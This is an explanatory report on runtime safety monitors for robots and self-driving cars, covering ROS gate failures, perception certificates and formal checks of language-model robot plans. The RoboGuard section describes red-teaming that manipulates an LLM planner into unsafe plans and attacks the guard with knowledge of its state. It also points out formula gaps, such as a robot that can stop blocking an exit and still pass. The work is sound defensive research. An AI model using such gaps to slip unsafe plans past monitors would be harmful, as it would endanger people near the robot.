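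### When the checker stops answering

ROSMonitoring keeps the rules in a separate checker so that developers can use any logic they like. As a result, every decision depends on the connection between the gate and the checker. Paltrinieri and Ferrando do not describe a time limit for a verdict or a default action if the connection fails.

If the checker freezes while the connection stays open, the gate keeps the connection locked as it waits for a verdict, so all other messages wait too. New goals don't reach Nav2 or the arm, which is safer than forwarding every command until a stop message arrives, as the Safe-ROS gate does. But the gate also holds up requests to cancel a drive that has already begun. An operator who pressed "cancel" would get no response, and the base would keep driving until Nav2 ended the task or someone used an emergency stop outside ROS.

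If the connection breaks altogether, the gate might refuse every message, crash or forward messages unchecked, depending on how its code handles the error.

A safer gate would set a time limit for each verdict and, if one came late, refuse new goals and cancel the active ones. It would also forward every cancel request immediately, without consulting the checker. In the benchmark, even the largest run added only about 20 milliseconds per goal, which covered several verdicts, so a limit of 100 milliseconds would rarely cause a false stop on similar hardware. A cancel request might still get lost, so the robot would also need a way to stop that doesn't depend on ROS.

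### Why proofs leave out the middleware

The most obvious obstacle to verifying ROS is its size. *Runtime Verification and Field-based Testing for ROS-based Robotic Systems* (Caldas, Piñera García et al., 2024) reports that one release contained more than 4,000 packages. A proof about message delivery would need only a small part of ROS, but it would also have to cover the network software and the operating system underneath.

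Concurrency makes even a small part hard to verify. The steps of two ten-step programs can interleave in 184,756 ways, and those of three in about 5.6 trillion. Model checkers can skip many equivalent orders, but the number left to check still grows quickly as programs are added.

The software also keeps changing. Caldas and colleagues describe developers who maintain separate versions of their software for the original ROS and ROS 2. ROS 2 users can also choose between several messaging libraries. A proof about one combination of version and library doesn't automatically apply to another.

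Until recently, such proofs also took too much expert work. The verification of seL4, a small operating system kernel, took about 20 person-years.

Luckcuck and colleagues therefore model only the most critical programs. For each program, they write a contract that states what the program assumes about its inputs and guarantees about its outputs. They combine the contracts to derive properties of the whole robot, and a tool generates monitors that check the contracts while the robot runs. They applied this method to a rover that inspects a nuclear store. The method doesn't require proving all of ROS correct, but combining the contracts is valid only if the messages between the programs arrive.

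### Relying less on the middleware

Separate hardware can enforce a rule without trusting the middleware. For the driving rule, a switch in the arm's cradle could cut power to the wheel motors unless the arm is resting in it. This would also stop a joystick program from driving the base with the arm extended. Allowing the robot to drive with its arm in a carry pose away from the cradle would require a small separate processor that reads the joint sensors directly. Cutting power is safe only if the wheels then brake, which they might not do on a ramp.

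A real-time operating system makes delays more predictable. Commercial ones such as QNX have safety-certified versions, and seL4 comes with proofs that it keeps programs from interfering with each other's memory. Neither the certification nor the proofs guarantee that the messaging software running on top is correct.

With predictable scheduling, engineers can calculate the longest delay from a sensor reading to a decision. Suppose a joint reading can be 20 milliseconds old when the robot sends it, spends up to 10 in transit, waits up to 15 for the connection and takes up to 10 to check. The decision may then rest on a reading 55 milliseconds old. A joint that turns at 60 degrees a second moves 3.3 degrees in that time, so the monitor has to allow for that much error in the arm's pose. Each figure must be an upper limit, not an average like those in the benchmark.

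Two adapted versions of ROS 2 help with parts of the problem. Space ROS, intended for spacecraft, adds code analysis and the kind of documentation aerospace reviewers expect. Micro-ROS runs on microcontrollers, usually with a small real-time operating system, so it could host a gate close to the motors. Messages from the main computer would still pass through ordinary software before reaching the gate.

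### Proofs written by AI

The argument that verification costs too much has weakened quickly. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, December 2025) argues that AI will make verification far cheaper. An AI can make many mistakes while it searches for a proof, because a small, trusted checker rejects every invalid attempt.

Less than a year later, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) described proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic's model Claude wrote them in a project with the company Theorem. The proofs run to 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source Libraries*, 2026). The work took a few weeks and covered 239 test programs (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points*, 2026), an average of about 750,000 lines of proof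 for each.

This changes the argument about size and versions as well as cost. If an AI can write proofs for 123 libraries in weeks, it may also be able to repair a proof whenever the code changes. But the proofs cover an easier kind of property than a robot needs from its middleware:

| | Anthropic's proofs | A guarantee about ROS 2 messages |
|---|---|---|
| Software | One program with a single thread | Many programs running at once |
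| Property | The program exits normally, without a crash or memory error | The right message arrives in time |
| Range | Any input under 64 megabytes | Any load and any order of events |
| Environment | A model of Linux and a RISC-V processor | The scheduler, the network and several computers |

Similar proofs for the code that decodes ROS messages could rule out one cause of crashes. They wouldn't show that a message arrives on time, and no proof about software can guarantee delivery over a wireless link that may fail.

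A proof about the messaging app Signal is closer to what the gate needs. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) used AI agents to prove security properties of Signal's protocol and connect them to the app's unmodified machine code. The 6.5 million lines of proof depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor rules that people have to trust. A ROS 2 action is also a protocol, so a similar proof might show that the gate never forwards an arm request while navigation is active. The gate and the checker are much smaller than ROS 2, and cost is no longer a good reason to leave them unverified.

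AI can also help with concurrency. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes how an Anthropic engineer had an AI formalise the code of a software toolkit, which led to 16 sets of fixes. Some were for race conditions, which are errors that depend on the order of concurrent steps. Tolmach and Klaus, who write for a verification company, caution that finding bugs this way doesn't establish that the code is correct. They argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing the right specification and model. Even if an AI proved that the gate enforces Paltrinieri and Ferrando's three rules, the arm could still unfold during a drive, because the rules allow it.

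## Self-driving cars: two attempts to bring perception into the guarantee

A monitor can check every command and still let a car hit a pedestrian the perception software missed. The proofs in the earlier cases assume that measured distances and positions are accurate to within a known error. On a public road, this is the assumption most likely to fail, and two research groups looked for ways to check it. One required the untrusted software to supply evidence that the road ahead is clear, and the other ran a simpler obstacle detector alongside the neural network.

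### Why proofs usually leave out perception

As with obstacles, no formula defines a pedestrian in terms of pixels, so "detects every pedestrian" is not a precise specification. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) points out that engineers use machine learning for perception because they have no short, explicit rule that connects sensor data to the right answer.

The networks are also too large for current proof methods. Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022) note in *Perception Simplex* that verifying even simple properties of a neural network is NP-complete, so the work can grow very quickly with the network's size. Existing proofs cover only small sets of inputs, such as slight variations on one test image. AI-written proofs may ease this problem, but they don't supply the missing specification.

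A monitor can't react to an object missing from its input, as with the glass door. Bansal and colleagues looked at four fatal crashes with published investigation reports. In three of them, the driving software failed to detect a truck, a trailer or a crash barrier in the car's path. In the fourth, it kept reclassifying a pedestrian and ended up ignoring the person. The Cruise software also lost track of a pedestrian. *Certified Perception for Autonomous Cars*, by Guajardo, Bryan and colleagues, cites a study of nearly 160,000 disengagements, in which a test driver or the software ended automated driving. Perception errors directly caused 21 per cent of them and may have contributed to another 53 per cent.

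In 2017, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules that assumes perception is correct. RSS assigns duties to each road user, such as keeping a safe distance, so that no accident happens if everyone fulfils them. The safe following distance is the distance from the earlier braking rule, calculated with the car's response time instead of the time between checks, minus the distance the car in front needs to stop.

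Suppose both cars are driving at 20 m/s. The rear car takes half a second to respond, may accelerate at 2 m/s² in the meantime, and then brakes at 4 m/s². It needs 65.4 metres to stop. The front car can brake at up to 8 m/s² and stops in 25 metres, so the safe distance is 40.4 metres. But if perception misses the front car, the rule has no distance to compare with 40.4 metres and permits full speed. Guajardo and colleagues note that RSS handles sensor errors statistically and isn't designed to correct mistakes in interpreting the data.

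### Why a simple detector may not be enough

An obvious remedy is to give the monitor its own, simpler perception. Jackson and colleagues considered this and decided against it, because they want a monitor to meet three demands at once:

- **Verifiable:** it is small and simple enough to prove correct or to test exhaustively.
- **Tolerant:** it intervenes only when the proposed action is dangerous.
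- **Sensitive:** it prevents accidents across a wide range of ordinary conditions, and doesn't merely make them less severe.

A monitor can have any two of three properties: being verifiable, tolerant or sensitive. Automatic emergency braking is simple enough to verify and tolerant, meaning it rarely stops a car without reason, but it isn't sensitive, because it may brake too late to prevent a collision. A monitor that applies RSS can be tolerant and sensitive, but it relies on the car's full perception software, which nobody can verify.

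The main example is falling snow, which reflects the laser pulses from a LiDAR scanner. A monitor that brakes only when more than 10 per cent of the reflections come from within the stopping distance will ignore a motorcycle that accounts for 8 per cent. A threshold of 1 per cent would catch the motorcycle, but heavy snow could stop the car on an empty road. A filter that separates snowflakes from small obstacles would allow a better threshold, but someone would then have to verify the filter.

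This argument relies on examples rather than a proof. It gives strong reason to think that a crude detector will fail in one way or another, but it doesn't establish how good a verifiable detector could be.

### Evidence signed by the sensor

Certified Control relies on the fact that checking an answer is often easier than finding it. The untrusted software does the difficult perception work and has to justify each action to the monitor:

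1. The LiDAR scanner adds a cryptographic signature to each reading.
2. The untrusted software removes the readings that it attributes to snow. It puts the rest into a certificate, together with the action it proposes.
3. The monitor checks the signatures and the readings. If they pass, it forwards the action. Otherwise it brakes.

Each reading is evidence that nothing solid stood between the sensor and the point of reflection, because light travelled straight there and back. The untrusted software can leave readings out, but the signatures prevent it from inventing or altering any. If the software mistakes a fallen branch for snow and drops the readings from it, the certificate has a gap in the shape of the branch, whereas a dropped snowflake leaves a gap of only a point or so.

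For a certificate that proposes to drive straight on, the monitor imagines an upright plane across the lane at the stopping distance and works out where each beam crosses it. If the stopping distance is 20 metres, a reflection 40 metres ahead and 2 metres to the right crosses the plane 1 metre to the right. The monitor then checks three conditions:

- **Distance:** every reflection comes from at least the stopping distance away.
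- **Spread:** each row of points reaches from one edge of the lane to the other, and the rows cover the full height that the car needs.
- **Density:** neighbouring points in a row, and neighbouring rows, are no further apart than set limits. Each point also lies close to the nominal height of its row.

Suppose the limits are 10 centimetres between points, 20 centimetres between rows and 5 centimetres of deviation from a row's height. Jackson and colleagues conclude that any obstacle within the stopping distance that is wider than 10 centimetres and taller than 25 centimetres would have blocked at least one beam, so a valid certificate rules it out.

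The figure for height is slightly too low. A point in the upper row may be 5 centimetres too high and the one beneath it 5 centimetres too low, so the gap can reach 30 centimetres, not 25. An obstacle 28 centimetres tall could fit between them. The argument works if the formula counts the permitted deviation twice.

### What Jackson and colleagues verified

For the safety argument, the team proved by hand that the monitor's code checks the stated conditions. They also proved that these conditions rule out obstacles of the stated size, using a lemma about points on a line: if no gap between neighboring points is longer than δ, every segment longer than δ contains a point. The automatic solver Z3 confirmed the lemma for 3 to 99 points. The mistake about height is in the step from one dimension to two, which Z3 didn't check.

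The code proof also has a gap. The model car ran an earlier version of the monitor, which also sorted the points. The team moved the sorting to the untrusted software to make the proof easier, and describes the two versions as functionally the same. The published listing is in Python but contains symbols that Python doesn't accept, so the proof covers an outline of the program, not code that anyone ran.

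The certificate also contains the stopping distance, the edges of the lane and the permitted gaps. If the untrusted software could set these values, it could make the stopping distance zero and pass every check, so a real system would have to take them from a trusted source. The model car always used the stopping distance for top speed, because it couldn't measure its speed accurately enough.

The monitor is 32 lines of code, compared with 2,162 for the software that filters snow and builds the certificate. Two general-purpose libraries account for 2,064 of those lines and the team's own certificate software for the other 98, so the ratio of almost 70 to 1 is less impressive than it seems. The gap would be wider in a production car, because its perception software is far larger and the monitor wouldn't need to grow with it.

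### Confetti, cables and lane markings

Jackson and colleagues tested the monitor on a one-tenth-scale car. They dropped confetti in front of it to imitate snow, and the monitor accepted the certificate as long as there was enough room ahead. They then laid out thin plastic cables to imitate branches and changed the untrusted software to wrongly filter them out. The monitor found the gaps and rejected the certificate. The paper doesn't give the number of trials or any error rates, so the tests show that the idea can work but not how often it fails.

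A second certificate, for lane markings, contains a camera image and the lane lines that the untrusted software found in it. The monitor checks that the lines are parallel, the right distance apart (12 feet on a US freeway) and aligned with bright edges in the image. In tests on recorded drives with openpilot, an open-source driving system, the monitor caught several mistaken lane lines, but it also rejected correct ones when queuing cars hid the markings or the paint had faded. Each check took about 0.18 seconds on a laptop, which the team considers too slow for a production car.

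The team implemented signatures for this certificate but not for the LiDAR version. The monitor accepted only images less than 0.8 seconds old, and stopped the car if no certificate arrived within 0.8 seconds. It caught all four kinds of misbehaviour the team tried: false lane lines, altered images, old images and missing certificates. The time limit closes a gap that the Safe-ROS gate left open, though a car at 20 m/s travels 16 metres in 0.8 seconds.

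Guajardo and colleagues extended the idea to whole scenes. Their certificate divides the LiDAR points into objects and gives each object a velocity, so the monitor can account for moving traffic. The monitor checks that each object's points are close together and move alike, that the points leave no holes in the view, that ground points are at ground level, and that no object is within the stopping distance. In a simulation of the 2018 crash in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian pushing a bicycle, the monitor found that the bicycle was too close and would have triggered emergency braking. But the scheme needs a three-dimensional velocity for every point, which ordinary LiDAR scanners don't measure, and the checks don't yet allow for sensor noise.

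### Certificates for train signs

*Certified Control for Train Sign Classification* (Roßbach and Leuschel, 2023) applied the design to German shunting signals. Three of these signals look much alike. Each is a white disc divided into two half-circles by a black bar, which is level, diagonal or upright. The level bar means "stop" and the other two allow the train to pass, so wrongly reporting "track free" is dangerous.

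A neural network finds a sign and passes the image, the sign's position and its predicted meaning to the monitor. The monitor looks for two separate shapes of similar area and angle, and checks that the angle is within 18 degrees of the expected one. These checks are a usable specification of the signs, and writing one for pedestrians would be much harder.

Roßbach and Leuschel pasted altered pictures of signs onto railway scenes, which gave them 28,283 images with 43,638 signs. They tested three sizes of network:

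| Network | False detections without monitor | With monitor | Correct detections without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano | 4,597 | 2 | 25,514 | 21,714 |
| Small | 3,545 | 3 | 26,790 | 22,831 |
| Medium | 5,944 | 0 | 22,728 | 20,460 |

The monitor removed nearly all the false detections, but also 10 to 15 per cent of the correct ones. Each check took about 0.7 milliseconds. The images came from a small number of originals, so the monitor may do worse on real signs. The researchers have not yet verified its code.

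The monitor checks only the signs the network reports, so it can block a false "track free" but can't detect a missed "stop". With the monitor in place, the system missed about half of all signs. The LiDAR certificate avoids this problem because it has to cover the whole lane, so anything the software overlooks leaves a gap in the coverage. A sign certificate would need similar evidence that a stretch of track contains no stop signal.

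### Perception Simplex: a second detector with known limits

Bansal and colleagues gave their monitor its own perception, and made this feasible by limiting what it has to detect. To avoid a collision, a car must determine how far away an obstacle is and which part of the road it blocks, but not whether it is a van or a cow. Underestimating the distance is safe, so only overestimates need a strict limit.

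The second detector uses Depth Clustering, an older LiDAR algorithm without machine learning. The LiDAR scanner spins a vertical stack of lasers. In each direction, the algorithm starts with the lowest laser and works upwards, calculating the slope from each reflection to the next. On a flat road the slope is zero. If the slope changes by more than 10 degrees, the algorithm marks that point and all higher ones as an obstacle.

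This rule is simple enough to analyse. Suppose two beams hit an upright obstacle, and the line from the last point on the road to the first point on the obstacle has a slope of α degrees. The slope changes from 0 to α, then from α to 90. These changes add up to 90 degrees, so at least one is 45 or more, well over the threshold. Two beams are therefore always enough to detect the obstacle, while one is enough only if α exceeds 10 degrees. Further results cover sloping obstacles, sloping roads, measurement noise, and vehicles whose bodies begin some way above the ground.

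While the car drives, the monitor compares the obstacles from Depth Clustering with those that the neural network reports. If the network has missed an obstacle that the car could hit before stopping, the monitor brakes. If the network has reported the obstacle, the monitor doesn't intervene, even if the car is about to hit it. The team gives the example of a deer. Hitting it may be better than swerving into another car, and the monitor can't determine which is worse. The guarantee therefore covers missed obstacles but not bad planning. The gates in the earlier cases protected against both because they checked the command.

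### From obstacle height to maximum speed

The two-beam result turns a minimum obstacle height into a speed limit. Suppose neighbouring beams are 0.2 degrees apart, which puts them about 0.0035D apart in height at a distance D. The lowest beam that hits the obstacle does so at most one gap above the road, and the next beam at most two gaps. An obstacle at least 0.007D tall is therefore always hit by at least two beams, so an obstacle of height h is certain to be detectable up to a distance of h/0.007.

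The car has to be able to stop within that distance. By the earlier braking rule, a car with a reaction time L and a braking rate a needs vL + v²/(2a) metres. Setting this equal to D and solving for v gives the maximum safe speed:

v = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL.

With a = 7.5 m/s² and L = 0.15 seconds, the results are:

| Lowest obstacle to avoid | Certain detection range | Maximum speed |
|---|---|---|
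| 10 cm | 14 m | 13.6 m/s (49 km/h) |
| 25 cm | 36 m | 22.1 m/s (79 km/h) |
| 50 cm | 72 m | 31.7 m/s (114 km/h) |

Regulators would have to set the minimum height, and the guarantee doesn't cover anything lower. Weather matters too. The paper's rule of thumb is that haze cuts the scanner's range to a tenth and dense fog cuts it to a hundredth. A scanner that reaches 100 metres in clear air would then reach 10 metres in haze, limiting the car to 11.2 m/s, and 1 metre in dense fog, limiting it to 2.9 m/s. The monitor therefore needs a reliable measure of visibility, which Bansal and colleagues leave to other work.

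For their simulated car they calculated a limit of 17.71 m/s (64 km/h), based on an obstacle 75 centimetres tall. This corresponds to a detection range of only about 21 metres, because the simulated scanner has just 32 beams spread over 41 degrees. They assumed a reaction time of 0.01 seconds, but their own measurements don't support this. In the worst case, the detector took 38 milliseconds and the comparison with the network's output another 10. Waiting for the next scan adds up to 100 milliseconds if the scanner completes ten a second. The corrected limits are lower:

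| Reaction time | Braking rate | Maximum speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.010 s, as assumed | 7.5 m/s² | 17.7 m/s |
| 0.048 s, worst measured computing time | 7.5 m/s² | 17.4 m/s |
| 0.148 s, including the wait for a scan | 7.5 m/s² | 16.7 m/s |
| 0.148 s, on a slippery road | 3.75 m/s² | 12.0 m/s |

Bansal and colleagues also assume that no messages are late or lost. Their safety margin is 10 centimetres, which the car covers in less than 6 milliseconds at the speed limit. The driving software runs on middleware much like ROS, where a delay that long would not be unusual, so the designer would have to add the longest possible message delay to the reaction time.

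### Recorded streets and simulated crashes

The team ran the detector on 16 clear-weather scenes from the Waymo Open Dataset, a public collection of recordings from self-driving cars. The scenes contained 98,224 labelled obstacles, counting each obstacle once per frame. Of these, 7,565 were far enough away for the method to apply and close enough to the car's path to pose a risk. An automatic comparison found that the detector had covered 7,402 of them. The researchers inspected the other 163 by hand and attributed 153 to inaccurate labels and 10 to a vehicle that the detector had split in two, so they counted no obstacles as missed.

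Zero misses in 7,565 cases is a good result, but it can't show that misses never happen. Even if the cases were independent, a true miss rate of up to 0.04 per cent would be consistent with it, and they aren't independent, because the same vehicle appears in many successive frames. The researchers also judged the doubtful cases themselves, and the scenes contained no fog or snow.

They then ran 2,400 simulations in which a car approached a stationary vehicle at 5 to 40 m/s from 10 to 100 metres away. In a third of the runs, they deleted the vehicle from the neural network's output. In another third, the car braked from the start, which is the best that any monitor could do. Below the 17.71 m/s limit, the monitor failed to prevent a collision only in conditions where braking from the start also failed. Above the limit, the monitored car crashed more often.

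The theorem covers only the step that separates obstacles from the road. Depth Clustering then groups the points and filters out noise, and nobody has proved that these later steps never discard a small obstacle. The guarantee also applies only to obstacles that are stationary or moving away, so it doesn't cover a pedestrian who steps into the road.

### What each design gives up

Perception Simplex can stop a car over a perception error that poses no danger. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same group, simulated a car passing an obstacle in the next lane that its neural network had missed. Without a monitor, the car finished all ten runs. With Perception Simplex, it finished one and braked to a halt in the other nine, because the monitor has no information about lanes.

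The 2026 design lets the monitor use the neural network's lane detection. If an obstacle is in the next lane, the car only releases the accelerator. With this rule, the car finished seven of the ten runs and still stopped every time for an obstacle in its own lane. In a separate test, the monitor reported the missed obstacle to the planner and let it look for another route before braking, and the car completed 29 of 39 runs.

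A theorem shows that using lane detection doesn't weaken the protection against missed obstacles, as long as the lane detection is correct. This makes lane detection part of the trusted base. If it places a stopped truck in the wrong lane, the monitor may not brake. The researchers treat lane and obstacle detection as independent because neither uses the other's output. But in their test car, both come from a single network with the same sensor inputs, so one foggy image could cause both to fail.

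Jackson and colleagues say that Certified Control meets all three demands. It has the stronger claim of the two designs to be verifiable, because its monitor is only 32 lines long, but its tolerance depends on the untrusted software. If a bug prevents that software from building a valid certificate, the car brakes on a clear road. The monitor also stops the car for a paper bag, because the bag leaves the same gap as a rock of the same size. The design gives up some sensitivity too, because the LiDAR certificate can miss a tall, thin pole and doesn't account for movement. Neither design disproves the argument that a monitor can fully meet only two of the demands.

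Both still depend on conditions that no proof about the monitor can establish:

| | Certified Control with LiDAR | Perception Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Readings are accurate and correctly signed | Every beam that meets a solid object returns |
| Other software | Lane edges and permitted gaps come from a trusted source | The later steps of the detector keep every obstacle |
| Timing | Readings are recent | Messages arrive complete and on time |
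| Obstacles | Larger than the permitted gaps, and stationary | Taller than the minimum height, and stationary or moving away |
| Car | Brakes stop it within the assumed distance | Brakes stop it within the assumed distance |

The sensor is the hardest of these to do without. Beams that point at the sky never return, so Guajardo and colleagues record them as points at an infinite distance. A very dark or mirror-like surface may also return nothing, and the certificate would then treat the surface as open space. Adding a different kind of sensor, such as radar, would reduce the chance that both miss the same object, but someone would have to analyse the radar's limits too.

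### Statistical bounds on perception errors

Other researchers accept that perception will sometimes be wrong and try to bound the error. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) describes "perception contracts", which assume that a vision system is accurate enough for a proof about the whole robot to work. A contract replaces the missing specification with an error bound, such as "the position is correct to within 20 centimetres", but someone still has to check whether the network meets that bound.

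Conformal prediction is a popular way to estimate such a number from data. Suppose engineers measure a network's error in 99 test runs, sort the results and take the 95th smallest as the bound. A new run is equally likely to fall at any place in the ranking, so its error stays within the bound with a probability of at least 95 per cent. The method needs no model of the network, but the new run must be exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that shuffling them all together would make no statistical difference.

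*Differentiable Optimization Layered Safety-Critical Control for Risk-Aware Navigation via Conformal Prediction* (2026) uses conformal prediction to enlarge each detected obstacle until it contains the real one with a chosen probability. The controller then avoids the enlarged shape. This protects against errors in size and position, but not against obstacles the network misses altogether, because there is no detected shape to enlarge.

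*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) combines such bounds with reachability analysis. Its example is a simulated one-tenth-scale racing car that takes a corner using LiDAR and a neural network. The turn lasts 5 seconds, or 50 control steps. To be 95 per cent sure about the whole turn, a simple method would need to be 99.9 per cent sure about each step, which takes at least 999 test runs and produces very wide bounds. Errors also add up, since a wrong position leads to a wrong steering command, which affects every later position.

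The team found that most large errors happened near the corner. They divided the track into regions, each with its own error bound, so that poor readings at the corner didn't widen the bounds elsewhere. With one set of nine regions, the reachable set stayed about 21 centimetres from the walls, and the perception errors stayed within their bounds in 97.5 per cent of 2,000 further runs. The calculation took 212 hours, so engineers have to do it before the car drives and can't use it as a check at each control step.

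*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) instead deals with errors while the car is driving. It starts from a controller that is safe with perfect perception and looks for one that remains safe when, for example, fog causes the network to misplace the lane. The new controller should also interfere as little as possible, which is the demand for tolerance again. The paper notes that this isn't easy to measure.

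### How a probability differs from a proof

The two kinds of result can be combined. If a proof shows that the car is safe whenever the perception error stays within a bound, and the error does so in 95 per cent of runs, then at least 95 per cent of runs are safe. The proof is still valid, but its condition on the perception error holds only with 95 per cent probability.

For a car, 95 per cent is very low. If the racing car took such a corner every 5 seconds, it could exceed its error bounds 36 times an hour and still meet the guarantee. Most of these errors might do no harm, but the guarantee no longer rules out a crash. Higher confidence takes far more data. Conformal prediction needs at least 999,999 test runs to limit the failure rate to one run in a million. Road testing has the same problem. Jackson and colleagues cite an estimate that cars would have to drive 275 million miles without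 a death to give 95 per cent confidence that they are about as safe as human drivers. A change to the software can invalidate the evidence, and testing then has to start again.

A probability is also an average over conditions like those in the tests. A network that is right 99 per cent of the time overall may be wrong most of the time in fog, if fog was rare in the data. A proof, by contrast, covers every case that meets its assumptions, however rare. If the proof for Perception Simplex assumes a visibility of 50 metres, it still applies in fog as long as the car can see that far.

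The difference matters most for an untrusted planner, which engineers can replace without repeating the monitor's proof. Geng and colleagues assume a fixed, known controller because the car's route determines which scenes its sensors record. A different planner might drive closer to the corner, where the network makes its largest errors. The old test runs would then no longer be representative, and the engineers would have to collect the statistics again.

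## Robots planned by language models: checking plans against formal rules

A language model is an untrusted planner that takes requests in ordinary words. If someone asks whether a door is closed, the model can find the door on the robot's map and list the commands for driving there and back. It can also send the robot into a building site or park it in front of a fire exit. A monitor that reads only distances and speeds can't prevent this, because those readings don't distinguish the floor in front of a fire exit from any other stretch of floor.

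*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) presents RoboGuard, which uses a second language model to write formal rules for the robot's surroundings and checks each plan against them. In simulation, RoboGuard cut the share of unsafe plans the robot carried out from 92.3 to 2.3 per cent. A theorem covers the check, but there is no proof that the language model writes the right rules.

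### From general rules to formulas

The people who set up the robot give RoboGuard a description of the robot's commands and a few general rules. In the main tests, the rules were to respect privacy, harm no one and avoid potentially hazardous areas.

While the robot works, its perception software builds a map of labelled regions and objects. Links between regions mark the routes the robot can take, and each object is linked to the region from which the robot can reach it. RoboGuard passes this map as text to its own language model (GPT-4o in the tests), which writes formulas for each general rule in turn. This model never receives the user's request, so a malicious user can't use the request to make it drop a rule.

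The formulas refer to commands applied to places on the map, such as goto(hall_1). A plan has to satisfy all of them.

### A small plan, step by step

Suppose the map contains a hall, an emergency exit with a door, and a construction area. A user asks the robot to check whether the door is closed and then return to the hall. RoboGuard's language model might write two formulas, using patterns from its instructions:

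| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| G(not goto(construction_area_1)) | Never go to the construction area |
| G(goto(exit_1) → F(not goto(exit_1))) | After going to the exit, eventually do something else |

RoboGuard converts the formulas into an automaton, a simple machine that reads the plan one command at a time and moves between a fixed set of states. The plan passes if the automaton finishes in a state marked as accepting. Here the planner proposes three commands:

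| Command | Construction rule | Exit rule |
|---|---|---|
| goto(exit_1) | Satisfied | Not yet satisfied |
| inspect(door_1) | Satisfied | Satisfied |
| goto(hall_1) | Satisfied | Satisfied |

The plan passes. A plan that ended with goto(exit_1) would fail, and so would any plan containing goto(construction_area_1).

When a plan fails, the published algorithm returns the formulas instead of the plan. It doesn't edit individual commands, so other software has to find a plan that satisfies the formulas. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes RoboGuard as reporting the violation to the planner, which then tries again. If the rejected plan ended at the exit, the planner could repair it by adding goto(hall_1).

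The example also shows how a sensible formula can fail to enforce what was intended. The exit rule is satisfied after inspect(door_1), although the robot is still at the exit, because the formula refers to commands, not positions. A plan that stopped there would pass the check and leave the robot blocking the exit.

The construction rule has a similar gap. The goto command finds the shortest route by itself, so a robot on its way to another region might drive through the construction area without any command naming it. The inspect command also drives the robot to the object's region, so a complete ban would have to include inspecting objects in the construction area.

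### An exact check of uncertain rules

The theorem states that RoboGuard's output always satisfies the formulas, whatever the planner proposes. This is the same kind of guarantee as for the earlier gates, but it covers only one step between a general rule and a safe robot:

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| People choose general rules that cover the dangers | Judgement |
| Perception puts the right labels on the map | Tests |
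| The language model writes the right formulas | Tests |
| The accepted plan satisfies the formulas | Theorem |
| The robot carries out each command safely | Outside the theorem |

The test robot used move_base, the navigation software that Safe-ROS treats as untrusted. RoboGuard can approve a trip to the hall, but another monitor has to keep the robot from hitting someone on the way.

If the language model wrote two formulas that contradicted each other, no plan could satisfy both, and the theorem's guarantee of a safe plan would fail. Software can detect such contradictions. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, recommend this check for machine-written specifications, along with checks that each one is well formed, traces back to a requirement and fits the system's observed behaviour. They think language models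 can help draft specifications but should not have the authority to approve them.

None of these checks can establish that a formula expresses what people meant. The exit rule above is well formed, free of contradictions and easy to trace to its purpose, yet it allows a blocked exit. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a review of robot manipulation, notes more generally that a formally valid plan can still miss the intended safety requirement. *SafeInferCom* (2026) describes a stricter approach, where the checker starts from an explicit formal specification, but acknowledges that translating ordinary language into such a specification would weaken the guarantee.

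### Tests of RoboGuard

Ravichandran and colleagues tested seven kinds of harmful behaviour, including blocking an emergency exit, entering a hazardous area and driving into a person. They worded each in ten ways and ran every version in three kinds of simulated surroundings, for 210 runs per condition. In most conditions they manipulated the planner, so the results describe a worst case rather than everyday use.

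| Condition | Unsafe plans without RoboGuard | With RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Manipulated planner | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| Manipulated planner, attacker can see RoboGuard's internal state | – | 5.2% |
| Real robot, manipulated planner | 100% | 0% |

The robot completed every harmless task, with or without RoboGuard, but the real-robot test included only ten such tasks. A guard that wrongly blocked a quarter of harmless tasks would still have about a 6 per cent chance of allowing ten in a row. The real-robot test also included only 35 harmful requests per condition, so the result is consistent with a true failure rate of up to 8 per cent.

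Ravichandran and colleagues trace the remaining failures to missing or unsuitable formulas. In some runs, for example, the language model had to recognise that a hammer can be a weapon as well as a tool. In the office-building tests, the share of unsafe plans rose from 4.3 to 12.8 per cent when the model had to write formulas without first reasoning step by step. A newer model than GPT-4o would probably miss fewer hazards.

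The map also limits RoboGuard. In one real-robot run, the map contained no people at first, so RoboGuard had no formula about them and let the robot explore. It added a formula about people after the robot's perception software detected a person. If the software had missed the person, RoboGuard would not have added the formula.

Wang and colleagues found a much smaller benefit in a household simulator, where the dangers included fire, electric shock and poisoning. Across 300 unsafe instructions and several kinds of manipulation, harmful outcomes fell from 47.7 per cent without a guard to 23.9 per cent with RoboGuard. They report that RoboGuard intervened in only 18 per cent of these episodes, too few to account for a drop of 24 percentage points. They attribute the drop to replanning, so they may not have counted every replanned episode as an intervention.

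The guard also took 7.59 seconds per episode, mostly because a language model has to write the formulas. That is acceptable before a robot sets off but far too slow to stop one that is already moving.

*LEASH* (2026) describes a newer system that combines safety gates with a shared safety policy. In a test with 92 simulated tasks and 13 on a real robot, the system lowered every planner's hazard rate and left task success about the same.

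### Rules written by people

People can write the formal rules themselves and leave the language model only the job of deciding which ones apply. Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*, built SafeGate this way. It processes a request in four steps:

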